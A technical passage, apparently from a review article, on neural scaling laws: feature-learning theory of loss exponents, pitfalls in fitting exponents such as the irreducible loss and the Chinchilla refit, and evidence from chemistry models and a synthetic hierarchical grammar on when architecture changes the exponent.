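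When the lazy exponent is b = 0.5, the growth of the kernel would raise the exponent to 0.75 if the loss kept falling at the lazy rate. But a faster fall leaves less error to drive that growth, which lowers the estimate to 0.625. With further corrections, the estimate converges to 2/3, where the two effects balance.

The better exponent appears only after a time of about g^(−(1+b)/(1−b)). With g = 0.1, this time is about 1,000 for b = 0.5 but 10^19 for b = 0.9. A target just on the hard side of the boundary would therefore show no change in exponent in any practical experiment.

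The same mechanism explains why the exponents for data and model size do not improve. Multiplying a kernel by a constant shortens training but does not change the function that ridgeless kernel regression converges to.

### Tests on trained networks

Bordelon and colleagues first trained four-layer networks on functions of an angle, where the kernel's eigenfunctions are waves. The eigenvalues fall with frequency k as 1/k² for ReLU activations and as 1/k⁴ for squared ReLU. A target whose wave amplitudes fall as 1/k² has q = 3. This target is easy for ReLU, with a predicted time exponent of 1.5, but hard for squared ReLU, where feature learning should raise the exponent from 0.75 to 0.86. Whether a target is easy or hard therefore depends on the network, and feature learning only partly makes up for a poorly suited kernel. The predictions closely matched the measured loss curves over a range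 of targets and activations.

The formula also worked well for a convolutional network trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits, where b was 0.3 and the predicted exponent was 0.46. On CIFAR-5M, a residual network with strong feature learning followed the prediction at first but later improved faster than predicted. In a small transformer trained on web text, stronger feature learning roughly doubled the time exponent. This result agreed with the theory only approximately and only early in training, and the theory assumes squared error, whereas the transformer used cross-entropy.

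The later improvement on CIFAR-5M suggests that the network did something the model rules out, such as creating features outside the span of the initial ones.

The model also helps to explain when width matters. Vyas, Atanasov and others reported in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023) that wide networks trained on fresh data follow nearly the same loss curve early in training, but that on harder tasks the curves separated as training went on. In the 2024 model, as in the lazy model, width also matters little until late in training. But a network that learns features learns faster, so it reaches the limit of its width sooner, after a time of about N^((1+a+q)/2) instead of N^(1+a). With the CIFAR-5M values, the time falls from N² to N^1.08.

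### When the data exponent improves

The data exponent does improve in real networks, as Bahri and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, and this model cannot explain why. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) found realistic settings where networks had significantly better data exponents than their own initial kernels, at both finite and infinite width. Even kernels taken from networks that had already trained on a fixed number of examples scaled worse than the networks themselves. The networks' kernels kept changing through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that they settle after a few passes through the data.

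*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) solves two models in which the data exponent improves because training finds the important directions. The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, so the initial kernel does not distinguish important directions from unimportant ones. The target's dependence on the i-th direction, however, falls in strength as i^(−β) for some β above 1/2.

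The simpler model is a diagonal network, which multiplies each input x_i by two trained weights, a_i and w_i, and adds up the results. It can represent only linear functions, with coefficients θ_i = a_i·w_i. Weight decay penalises the squared weights, and for a given product θ_i, the smallest possible value of a_i² + w_i² is 2|θ_i|. Weight decay therefore penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, as in the LASSO. The LASSO sets small coefficients to exactly zero, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty only shrinks them.

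With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 noiseless examples, minimum-norm least squares on fixed features still has 90 per cent of its initial loss, because it learns only a tenth of the target's component in each direction. The diagonal network learns mainly the strong directions, and for β = 1 its loss falls as 1/D, up to logarithmic factors.

A diagonal network has an advantage, because the important directions coincide with its input coordinates. The other model, a quadratic network, has to find them among all possible directions. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and its output depends on the hidden weights W only through the matrix S = WᵀW. Weight decay penalises the sum of this matrix's eigenvalues, which favours solutions that use few directions. Since each direction consists of d numbers, the quadratic network needs d times as many examples. If n stands for D in the diagonal network and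 D/d in the quadratic one, both have the same exponents under the best weight decay, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Labels | Range of n | Exponent in n |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Well below d | 2β − 1 |
| Noisy | Well below d^(2β) | 1 − 1/(2β) |
| Noisy | Well above d^(2β) | 1 |

The target's power falls as i^(−2β), so q = 2β − 1. The first two exponents are then q and q/(1 + q), the same as for kernel regression without and with label noise, respectively. Feature learning thus lets a network with an uninformative kernel reach the exponents of a kernel that already ranks the target's components correctly.

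### Plateaus and the spectrum of the weights

With fixed weight decay ρ, the loss exponent can take several values as the amount of data grows. The table describes the noisy-label case, with the spectra for the quadratic network. Strong weight decay here means ρ is well above d^(β−1/2), and weak means ρ is below 1/√d.

| Weight decay | Range of n | Loss | Eigenvalues of the trained S |
|---|---|---|---|
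| Strong | Up to ρ√d | Plateau | All zero |
| Strong | Up to ρ·d^(β+1/2) | (ρ√d/n)^(2−1/β) | A few large ones, the rest zero |
| Strong | Up to ρ²d | (ρd/n)² | A heavy tail like the target's, shifted down |
| Strong | Above ρ²d | d/n | A heavy tail |
| Weak | Well below d | n^(−(1−1/(2β))) | Outliers above a bulk of small values |
| Weak | Approaching d | Rises to a peak | A bulk that dominates the error |
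| Weak | Well above d | d/n | A shrinking bulk, later a heavy tail |

For β = 1 and strong weight decay, the local exponent rises from 0 to 1, then to 2, and falls back to 1. The exponent of 2 occurs because the distortion from too much weight decay is shrinking, not because learning is unusually efficient.

The trained spectrum explains these changes. Its eigenvalues are those of the target's matrix plus random noise, reduced by an amount that depends on the weight decay, with negative values set to zero. Eigenvalues separate from the bulk correspond to learned features. The bulk is noise that the network has fitted, and it hides features that are still too weak to detect.

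With weak weight decay, the number of outliers grows as n^(1/(2β)), so for β = 1 it doubles when the data quadruple. Adding up the power of the remaining directions gives the exponent 1 − 1/(2β). Closer to n = d, the network keeps learning features, but the fitted noise grows faster and the loss rises. The best weight decay is just strong enough to remove the bulk.

Earlier studies had observed that large networks with heavy-tailed weight spectra tend to generalise well. In the quadratic network, such a spectrum appears when there are enough data to recover nearly the whole target. With less data, the spectrum of the best solution has a few outliers and many zeros, so a heavy tail is not always a sign of optimal training.

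Defilippis and colleagues found excellent agreement between the theory and trained networks with 100 to 800 inputs. Their equations have been proved only when n and d grow in proportion and the weight decay stays constant, and they assumed that the equations also hold outside these conditions. They analysed the minimum of the training loss, so the results do not include the effects of limited training time.

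### From a data-dependent exponent to 1

A single network can have a data-dependent exponent at first and a universal one later. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies noisy labels from a teacher network with k hidden neurons, where k is proportional to the number of inputs d. Each neuron computes one feature, and the weight of the i-th feature in the output, v_i, falls as i^(−β), again with β above 1/2. The paper calculates the lowest error that any method could achieve from the same data.

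A feature is learnable only if its signal-to-noise ratio

(D/d) · v_i² / (σ² + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and ε is the current error, which acts as further noise. As data grow, features cross the threshold one after another, and the network's knowledge of each jumps abruptly from nothing to a good approximation. The number of learnable features, k_c, grows as (D/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches k.

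Each learned feature has d weights to estimate and so contributes an error of about d/D. The features not yet learned contribute at most a similar total, which gives

ε ≈ k_c · d/D

up to a constant factor. While k_c is still growing, the exponent is 1 − 1/(2β). Nguyen and Barbier call this the feature-learning regime. Once k_c reaches k, more data only refine the features already found, and the exponent is 1 for every β.

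For β = 1, k_c is about √(D/d), and the change comes at about D = k²d. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, leaving out constant factors, the formulas give:

| Examples D | Learnable features | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 80,000 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 2 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 8 million | 100 | 0.0025 |

Quadrupling the data from 20,000 to 80,000 examples halves the error (an exponent of 1/2), while going from 2 million to 8 million cuts it to a quarter (an exponent of 1). In this last stage the error is kd/D, the number of hidden weights divided by the number of examples, as in least squares with a fixed number of parameters. The exponent becomes universal because none of the teacher's features are left to learn.

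This growth in k_c may also explain why the pre-trained kernels of Vyas and colleagues did not catch up. A kernel pre-trained on a fixed number of examples has a fixed set of features, whereas a network trained on more data can also learn weaker ones.

Nguyen and Barbier compared the theory with student networks trained with Adam. Students with about k_c neurons had data exponents close to the predicted ones in both regimes. Wider students did worse because they fitted directions that the data could not determine. With twice as many examples as hidden weights in the teacher, a student narrower than the teacher generalised better than one of the same width. Below the best width, the error fell with width with an exponent of 2β − 1. At β = 1 this equals the variance-limited width exponent of 1, but unlike that exponent, it depends on the target.

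Adam did not learn the weakest 5 per cent or so of the features, so the measured exponent fell below 1 at the largest datasets. The derivation is not rigorous. The simulations of the best possible learner started with the learnable features already in place, so they confirm the predicted errors but do not test the predicted number of learnable features. However, related models with other activations and much narrower teachers have the same exponent, so the formula 1 − 1/(2β) may be universal across these models, even though β depends on the target.

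### Features in deeper networks

With two hidden layers, the data-dependent regime can disappear. Nguyen and Barbier found that if both layers have widths proportional to d, nothing is learnable until D reaches about k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. At that point, the whole first layer and the strongest features of the second become learnable in a single jump. Beyond that point, the error falls as k₁d/D, so the exponent is 1 regardless of how the strengths of the second-layer features decay.

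*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a layered target that keeps the data-dependent exponent. The target's first-layer features are random polynomials of degree p in the inputs. The next layer squares these features and sums them with weights that fall as i^(−β), and a final function maps the sum to the label.

The learning method works one layer at a time. It combines the labels and polynomials of the inputs into a large matrix, whose leading eigenvectors estimate the features. Feature i contributes an eigenvalue of about i^(−β), while random variation in the data contributes noise of about √(d^p/D). Feature i therefore rises above the noise once the number of examples, D, exceeds about d^p · i^(2β). For p = 2, β = 1 and d = 100 input dimensions, the method needs roughly 10,000 examples for the strongest feature, 40,000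 for the next and a million for the tenth. A kernel method that treats all input directions alike would need well over d^(2p) examples to learn the target, which is 100 million in this case.

Once the method has learned m features, the remaining error is the sum of i^(−2β) over all i above m, or about m^(−(2β−1)). Since m grows as (D/d^p)^(1/(2β)), the data exponent is again 1 − 1/(2β). Although the labels contain no noise, the method has the exponent for noisy labels rather than the faster 2β − 1, because it searches for each feature in the full labels, where the other features act as noise.

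Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved that the method recovers each feature above its threshold and fails clearly below it. Both results are needed, because recovery alone would give only an upper limit on the error. For β above 1/2, where the loss follows a power law, the proof of the exponent covers only a linear final function. Most of the experiments used β = 0.4, so they test the order in which features appear more directly than the exponent. The method also has the target's layered structure built in, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn it during training.

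## How are exponents measured, and how do the fits mislead?

Researchers estimate an exponent by training a series of networks, recording the final test loss of each and fitting a formula to the losses. The estimate depends on the formula, the choice of runs and how well each network trained. Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates for each setting and kept the best result, because a learning rate that suits small models better than large ones would distort the estimate.

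There are three common ways to measure the exponents. A one-variable fit holds either the data or the model size fixed, varies the other, x, and fits the losses to L = E + A·x^(−α). A joint fit uses all the runs at once to estimate the five constants of the Chinchilla law. The third method trains models of several sizes on each of several compute budgets and fits a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best model size. The best size grows as a power of compute, and this method estimates that power, α_D/(α_N + α_D), but not α_N and α_D separately.

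### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Suppose the true law is L = 2 + x^(−0.3), where L is the loss and x is the amount of data relative to the smallest dataset. The last three columns show the exponent you would estimate by drawing a straight line on a log-log plot between each row and the previous one, after subtracting a different amount from the loss in each column.

| x | Loss | Drop from previous row | Nothing subtracted | 2 subtracted | 2.05 subtracted |
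|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | | | | |
| 10 | 2.501 | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 0.250 | 0.046 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.126 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.063 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

A straight line fitted through all five points without subtracting the irreducible loss has an exponent of 0.04, less than a seventh of the true value. The apparent exponent at any point is the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, so it shrinks as the networks improve. Subtracting slightly too much raises the exponent instead, and an error of 0.05 more than doubles it in the last row.

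Using the drops in loss avoids this problem, because subtracting one loss from another cancels the irreducible part. Here the drop halves with each tenfold increase in data, so the exponent is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. But the drops soon become small compared with the noise. An error of 0.01 in the final loss would change the last estimate to 0.24 or 0.38, depending on the sign of the error.

Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the irreducible loss when fitting six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. The omission nearly halved the size exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

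### Refitting the Chinchilla data

Refitting the same formula to the original Chinchilla training runs gave different exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter and fitted the formula to the rest.

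| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| Size exponent α_N | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| Data exponent α_D | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Compute exponent α_C | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it. This produced a confidence interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent of C in the formula for the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team had fewer than 500. The team also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

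The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical advice robust to changes in the analysis. That advice depends on the ratio of the two exponents, so it can be more robust than the estimate of either exponent.

Each of the two joint fits uses a single data exponent for all model sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues instead fitted a separate data curve for each model size in the reconstructed runs. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they removed two extreme outliers. The squared error was about a sixth of the joint fit's, which is unsurprising with so many more free constants.

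The data exponent may therefore change with model size. One reason, from the theory, is that a data curve at fixed model size passes from the resolution-limited law to the 1/D law, so a fit to part of the curve can give an intermediate value. But the spread could also come from the fitting. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponents were sensitive to the range of data included, and their confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty.

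### Different formulas for the same runs

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of these terms to a further power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The excess loss falls as N^(−kα) with unlimited data and as D^(−kβ) with unlimited model size, so the exponents to compare are kα and kβ. The team fitted both formulas to Farseer, an existing collection of 404 runs, and to SK-Grid, 134 runs of their own.

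| Runs | Formula | E | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla, k = 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Farseer | Coupled, k = 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla, k = 1 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid | Coupled, k = 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Changing the formula lowers the exponents by a third to a half. No run was large enough for the loss to level off, so a slow fall towards a low limit looks much like a faster fall towards a higher one. Videau and colleagues therefore do not take the value of 0.03 as evidence that the irreducible loss is almost zero.

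However, the runs are evidence against the additive formula. Under that formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. Videau and colleagues estimated that larger models generally gained more. On SK-Grid, the coupled formula also reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on three held-out runs larger than any in the fit. The random feature model with the best ridge penalty has roughly this coupled form, with inner exponents of 1 and k = a. But on the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

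Even with the formula fixed, many sets of constants can fit almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four collections of runs, including Chinchilla's, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure's error was 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

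The choice of runs can make this ambiguity worse. Many studies train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, so N and D rise together. If the two exponents are also nearly equal, the size and data terms have almost the same shape, and the fit can determine their sum but not each term's contribution. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined 24 published sets of runs and found that 13 had too little variety in this ratio to pass their test. In their own experiments, with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to runs with more varied ratios predicted held-out losses better in 97 per cent of comparisons.

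The parabola method introduces a different error when α_N and α_D are unequal. The true curve is then lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to noise-free losses from the Chinchilla formula. When the model sizes were centred on the best one, the shift was the same at every compute budget, so the exponent was correct but the coefficient was wrong. Real experiments are rarely that well centred. For the published runs behind Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the whole formula. Removing off-centre and nearly flat curves eliminated most of the resulting waste of compute.

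### Which parameters to count

A language model's embedding is a table that assigns a vector to each token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their parameter counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the Chinchilla models closely follow

N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embedding. With N at one million, the full model has 5.7 million parameters, but with N at one billion, the embedding adds only 5 per cent.

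For very small models, the total parameter count N_total grows only as N^(1/3), where N excludes the embedding. A loss that falls as N_total^(−α_N) therefore falls as N^(−α_N/3), so leaving out the embedding cuts the apparent size exponent to a third of its value. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.51 when the embedding is counted, but as C^0.76 in the small-model limit when it is not.

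Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law over the range of model sizes Kaplan and colleagues used, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The optimal model size grew with compute C as C^0.74 with the original constants and C^0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the C^0.73 Kaplan and colleagues reported. They also trained five small models, for which the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Barkeshli and colleagues found nearly the same shift in two-layer transformers.

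The exponent for loss against compute also shifts. When Pearce and Song fitted the simulated losses without an irreducible term, as Kaplan and colleagues had, they got 0.066 to 0.069 instead of the Chinchilla law's 0.15 to 0.18. Most of the apparent conflict between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies therefore comes from how they counted parameters and fitted the curves.

### What a better fit shows

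Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a much more flexible formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends and gives each scarce resource its own limit. Further terms let the loss rise again when a model overfits or the learning rate is too high. The team fits the formula to some of the runs, tests it on others, and reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler formulas.

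A formula that predicts held-out runs well has captured a real regularity. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a formula with adjustable bends can fit the curves that many different mechanisms would produce. A restrictive formula is more informative when it fails, as the additive one did on Farseer and SK-Grid. Extra constants do not guarantee better predictions. In most of Videau and colleagues' tests, a nine-constant formula did worse than their own six-constant formula.

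### Tests that tell the regimes apart

Since a fitted exponent rarely identifies its own cause, the best evidence comes from experiments in which the possible explanations predict different outcomes.

One such experiment averages the predictions of n networks that differ only in their random starting weights. With squared error, this divides the variance between networks, V, by n and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. If single networks have a loss of 0.30 and averages of ten have a loss of 0.21, then V is 0.10 and the rest is 0.20. If V is much smaller than the improvement from widening the network, random initialisation cannot explain that improvement. If averaging gives most of the improvement that widening does, as it did in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, limited capacity cannot be the main explanation. Because all n networks share the same training examples, measuring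 the variance from the choice of examples requires independent training sets.

Researchers can also measure the plateau instead of fitting it. For a lazily trained network, the kernel gives the infinite-width loss. For a small model, a run on far more data than the others approximates the infinite-data loss. The variance-limited laws predict that the loss minus this limit falls with an exponent of 1 for every dataset. A clearly different exponent, well inside the range where the theory should apply, would rule out those laws for that network. If the gap to the kernel's prediction never closes as width grows, the network is not approaching the lazy limit.

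An exponent near 1 rules out less, because resolution-limited exponents can also be close to 1. Equal exponents also don't imply the same mechanism. Width and data had similar exponents in the experiments of Nikolaou and colleagues, but wider networks started with a larger kernel, while more data made the kernel grow faster during training.

A third test checks whether curves for different model sizes collapse onto one. Under the Chinchilla law,

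(L − E) · D^(α_D) = B + A · D^(α_D)/N^(α_N)

so plotting the left side against D^(α_D)/N^(α_N) should put every run on the same line. If no choice of constants achieves this, a single pair of exponents cannot describe all the runs. A successful collapse does not single out the Chinchilla law, because the formulas of Kaplan and Videau and their colleagues also produce one. The shape of the curve can distinguish them, since it is straight for the additive law and bends for the coupled ones.

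Finally, changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed tests whether the exponent is independent of the data, and the reverse tests whether it is independent of the architecture. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a table of word-pair probabilities, on text that one-layer and two-layer transformers had generated and on real web text:

| Training data | Layers in the network | Size exponent | Data exponent |
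|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair table | 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text | 4 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The first four rows show that the size exponent depends on the data, at least for these small networks. The evidence that the data exponent does too is weaker, because its values differ less and vary by 0.05 to 0.09 between model sizes. Doubling the number of layers had no clear effect on either exponent, which rules out a large effect from this change but not from others.

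Such comparisons can identify a cause only if one thing changes at a time. In another experiment on web text, the size exponent was 0.35 under standard scaling of the starting weights and learning rates, and 0.50 under a scheme designed to preserve feature learning in wide networks. But training sequence length and batch size also differed, so we can't tell from this result which change raised the exponent.

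## When does architecture change the exponent?

For years, most evidence suggested that a better architecture lowers the whole scaling curve without making it steeper. In the 2017 survey by Hestness and colleagues, two kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent on the same text. In 2022 Bansal and others found much the same for machine translation. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reports that the data exponents in that translation study mostly stayed the same when the architecture changed, or when the training text was filtered or had random noise added. The exponents got worse when the training data included back-translated text, which another translation model had produced. The manifold theory, which ties the exponent to the dimension of the data, also suggests that architecture should not affect it. If architecture does change the exponent, small experiments can favour a design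 that is worse at larger scale.

Bahri and colleagues found an early sign that architecture can change the exponent. They trained residual networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, with depths from 10 to 40 layers and widths from 1 to 12 times a base width. Depth had only a mild effect on the data exponent, while increasing the width raised it until it levelled off.

A narrow network may have a lower fitted exponent because it approaches its plateau within the range of dataset sizes tested, not necessarily because it learns different structure. Widening the network lowers the plateau, and beyond some width the plateau no longer affects the fit, as in the experiment. A fair comparison of data exponents therefore requires both architectures to be large enough.

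### Built-in symmetry

The largest measured differences in exponent come from chemistry. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trains networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. A network is equivariant if its construction guarantees that its predictions follow this rule.

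All four architectures pass messages between nearby atoms. The unconstrained one receives raw position differences and must learn the effect of rotation from examples. The other three have symmetry built in, each in a different way. The training set had 34 million molecules (about 920 million atoms), and each network trained on each molecule once.

| Network | Geometric information it uses | α_D | α_N | α_C | Compute needed to halve the loss |
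|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw position differences | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Features with finer directional detail | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 6 times |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the four data exponents do not overlap. Since these exponents come from single passes through the data, they also reflect training time. The exponents for data and model size rise together, so the best model size for a compute budget C grows roughly as C^0.5 for all four networks, even though their losses fall at very different rates.

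The manifold argument does not explain these differences. An average molecule in the dataset has 27 atoms and so 81 coordinates. Ignoring rotations removes three dimensions, which would raise 4/d by about 4 per cent if d were 81. But the data exponent of eSEN is 140 per cent larger than the unconstrained network's. Removing three dimensions could have that large an effect only if d were about 5, which is implausibly low for such varied molecules.

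Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry during training by adding a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, but the compute exponent stayed at 0.14. Since each step processed six versions of each molecule, reaching a given loss took about six times the compute.

In another experiment, they trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes. Without randomly rotated copies of the data, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and the power law broke down. Adding them restored the exponent of 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute, so showing the network more rotations did not have the same effect as building the symmetry in.

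However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, receives information from atoms up to 10 ångströms away, while the others have a limit of 6. In a cleaner comparison within eSEN, raising the highest order of its geometric features from 2 to 4 increased the compute exponent.

The unconstrained networks also covered a wider range of sizes, from 0.2 to 79 million parameters. The eSEN networks had only 0.4 to 3.7 million, so their size exponent of 0.82 comes from an eightfold range. An earlier study by Brehmer and others, on a different geometric task, also found larger data exponents for equivariant networks, but it found a larger size exponent for unconstrained ones. The evidence that symmetry improves the data exponent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the size exponent.

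### A grammar with hidden levels

The chemistry experiments only measure exponents, but theorists can derive them for the random hierarchy model, an artificial language that Cagnetta, Petrini and others introduced in 2024 to study why depth helps. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to compare transformers with convolutional networks.

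The model generates each string from a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces this symbol with s symbols of the next level, much as a grammar splits a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Further rules replace each of these in the same way, so after L levels the string has s^L tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules, drawn at random when the grammar is created. Two different symbols never produce the same group of s symbols, so a string determines all its hidden symbols.

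An important quantity is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar allows:

f = m / v^(s−1)

With s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, the grammar allows 64 of the 256 possible pairs at each level, so f = 1/4. Four levels give strings of 16 tokens. The network has to predict the last token from the other 15.

The simplest method is to count which token follows each context, but this requires seeing nearly every context. The grammar can produce about 17 billion different strings of 16 tokens, and a fifth level would multiply that number by about 4 billion, so the data needed grows exponentially with string length. In their 2026 paper on the statistics of text, Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to have the same difficulty because the context is a single input whose dimension grows with its length, but they did not measure this.

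A deep network can avoid the problem by replacing each group of tokens with the hidden symbol that produced it. The prediction then depends on only (s−1)L + 1 quantities, counting both hidden symbols and neighbouring tokens. In the example, that is 5 quantities instead of 15 tokens.

### How much data each level takes

The network never sees the hidden symbols, but it can infer them from correlations. The tokens outside a group depend on the group only through its hidden symbol. All m groups that a symbol can produce therefore have the same correlation with the last token, and the network can treat them as synonyms. To recognise them as synonyms, it needs enough data to distinguish real correlations from chance ones.

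Suppose r links in the tree separate the group's hidden symbol from the last token. Each link involves a random choice among m rules, which divides the average squared correlation by m. Leaving out a common factor, the squared correlation is (1 − f)/(v·m^r) and the squared sampling noise is 1/D. The network can detect the correlation when

D > v·m^r / (1 − f)

To use a context of s^(ℓ+1) tokens, a transformer has to detect correlations between the last token and the most distant groups in that context. The path climbs ℓ + 1 links from the last token to a common ancestor and descends ℓ links to the hidden symbol just above the group, so r = 2ℓ + 1. Each extra level adds two links and takes m² times as much data. It also multiplies the excess loss by about f. Combining the two gives

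α_D = log(1/f) / (2 log m)

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Once it has learned which groups are synonyms near the end of the string, where the correlations are strongest, it can recognise them everywhere else. It can then look for correlations between the last token and groups of hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree than groups of tokens. The path still climbs ℓ + 1 links but now descends only one, so r = ℓ + 2. Each extra level takes only m times as much data, and the exponent doubles:

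α_D = log(1/f) / log m

In the example grammar, these formulas give an exponent of 0.5 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks. The thresholds, up to a constant factor, are:

| Usable context | Examples for a transformer | Examples for a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 8 tokens | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 16 tokens | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The exponents depend on the data as well as the architecture. For m = 6 and v = 24, they fall to 0.39 and 0.77.

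Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formulas by training four-layer networks on fresh strings at every step. The transformers' loss fell in stages, each close to the best possible loss for a context of 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. For several values of m and v, the overall decay followed the predicted power laws for both architectures. They also changed parts of the input to see what the transformer's last layer represented. During training, that layer became sensitive to changes in a hidden symbol but much less so to which of the symbol's rules had produced the tokens below it.

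Two control experiments help identify the cause. The convolutional networks used plain gradient descent and the transformers used Adam, so the team also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned more slowly by a constant factor, but its loss fell with the same exponent. In the second experiment, networks with the same local connections as the convolutional ones but separate weights at each position matched them for the first two stages, then learned more slowly and followed the transformer's curve, up to a constant factor. Sharing weights across positions therefore accounts for most of the convolutional networks' later advantage.

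The convolutional networks had a large advantage, though, because they had one layer for each level of the grammar and filters that covered exactly one group at a time. Real sentences do not split so regularly, so the result does not imply that convolutional networks should beat transformers on real text. Four levels are also a short range over which to test a power law.

### Constant and growing costs

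The grammar suggests a general condition for when architecture changes the exponent. Suppose one architecture's loss falls as D^(−α), and a second needs c times as much data to learn each piece of the same structure. If c is constant, the second curve is a shifted copy of the first and the exponent is the same. If the second architecture instead needs data proportional to D^κ to learn what the first learns from D examples, its loss falls as D^(−α/κ).

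On the random hierarchy model, κ is 2, because each additional level multiplies the data a transformer needs by m² and the data a convolutional network needs by m. The penalty on rotated copies in the chemistry experiments is an example of a constant factor, since it multiplied the compute for every step by six. If the unconstrained network and eSEN learn the same structure, their data exponents imply a κ of about 2.4.

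Wang develops a related idea for model size. In this model, the target is a sum of independent components whose power falls as i^(−(1+q)), and a network of size N learns N of them exactly. If it learns the strongest ones first, the loss falls as N^(−q). Another architecture might miss some strong components while learning many weaker ones. Suppose it learns the first N^ρ components without a gap, with ρ at most 1. Wang proves that the exponent then lies between

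ρq and min( q, ρ(1+q) )

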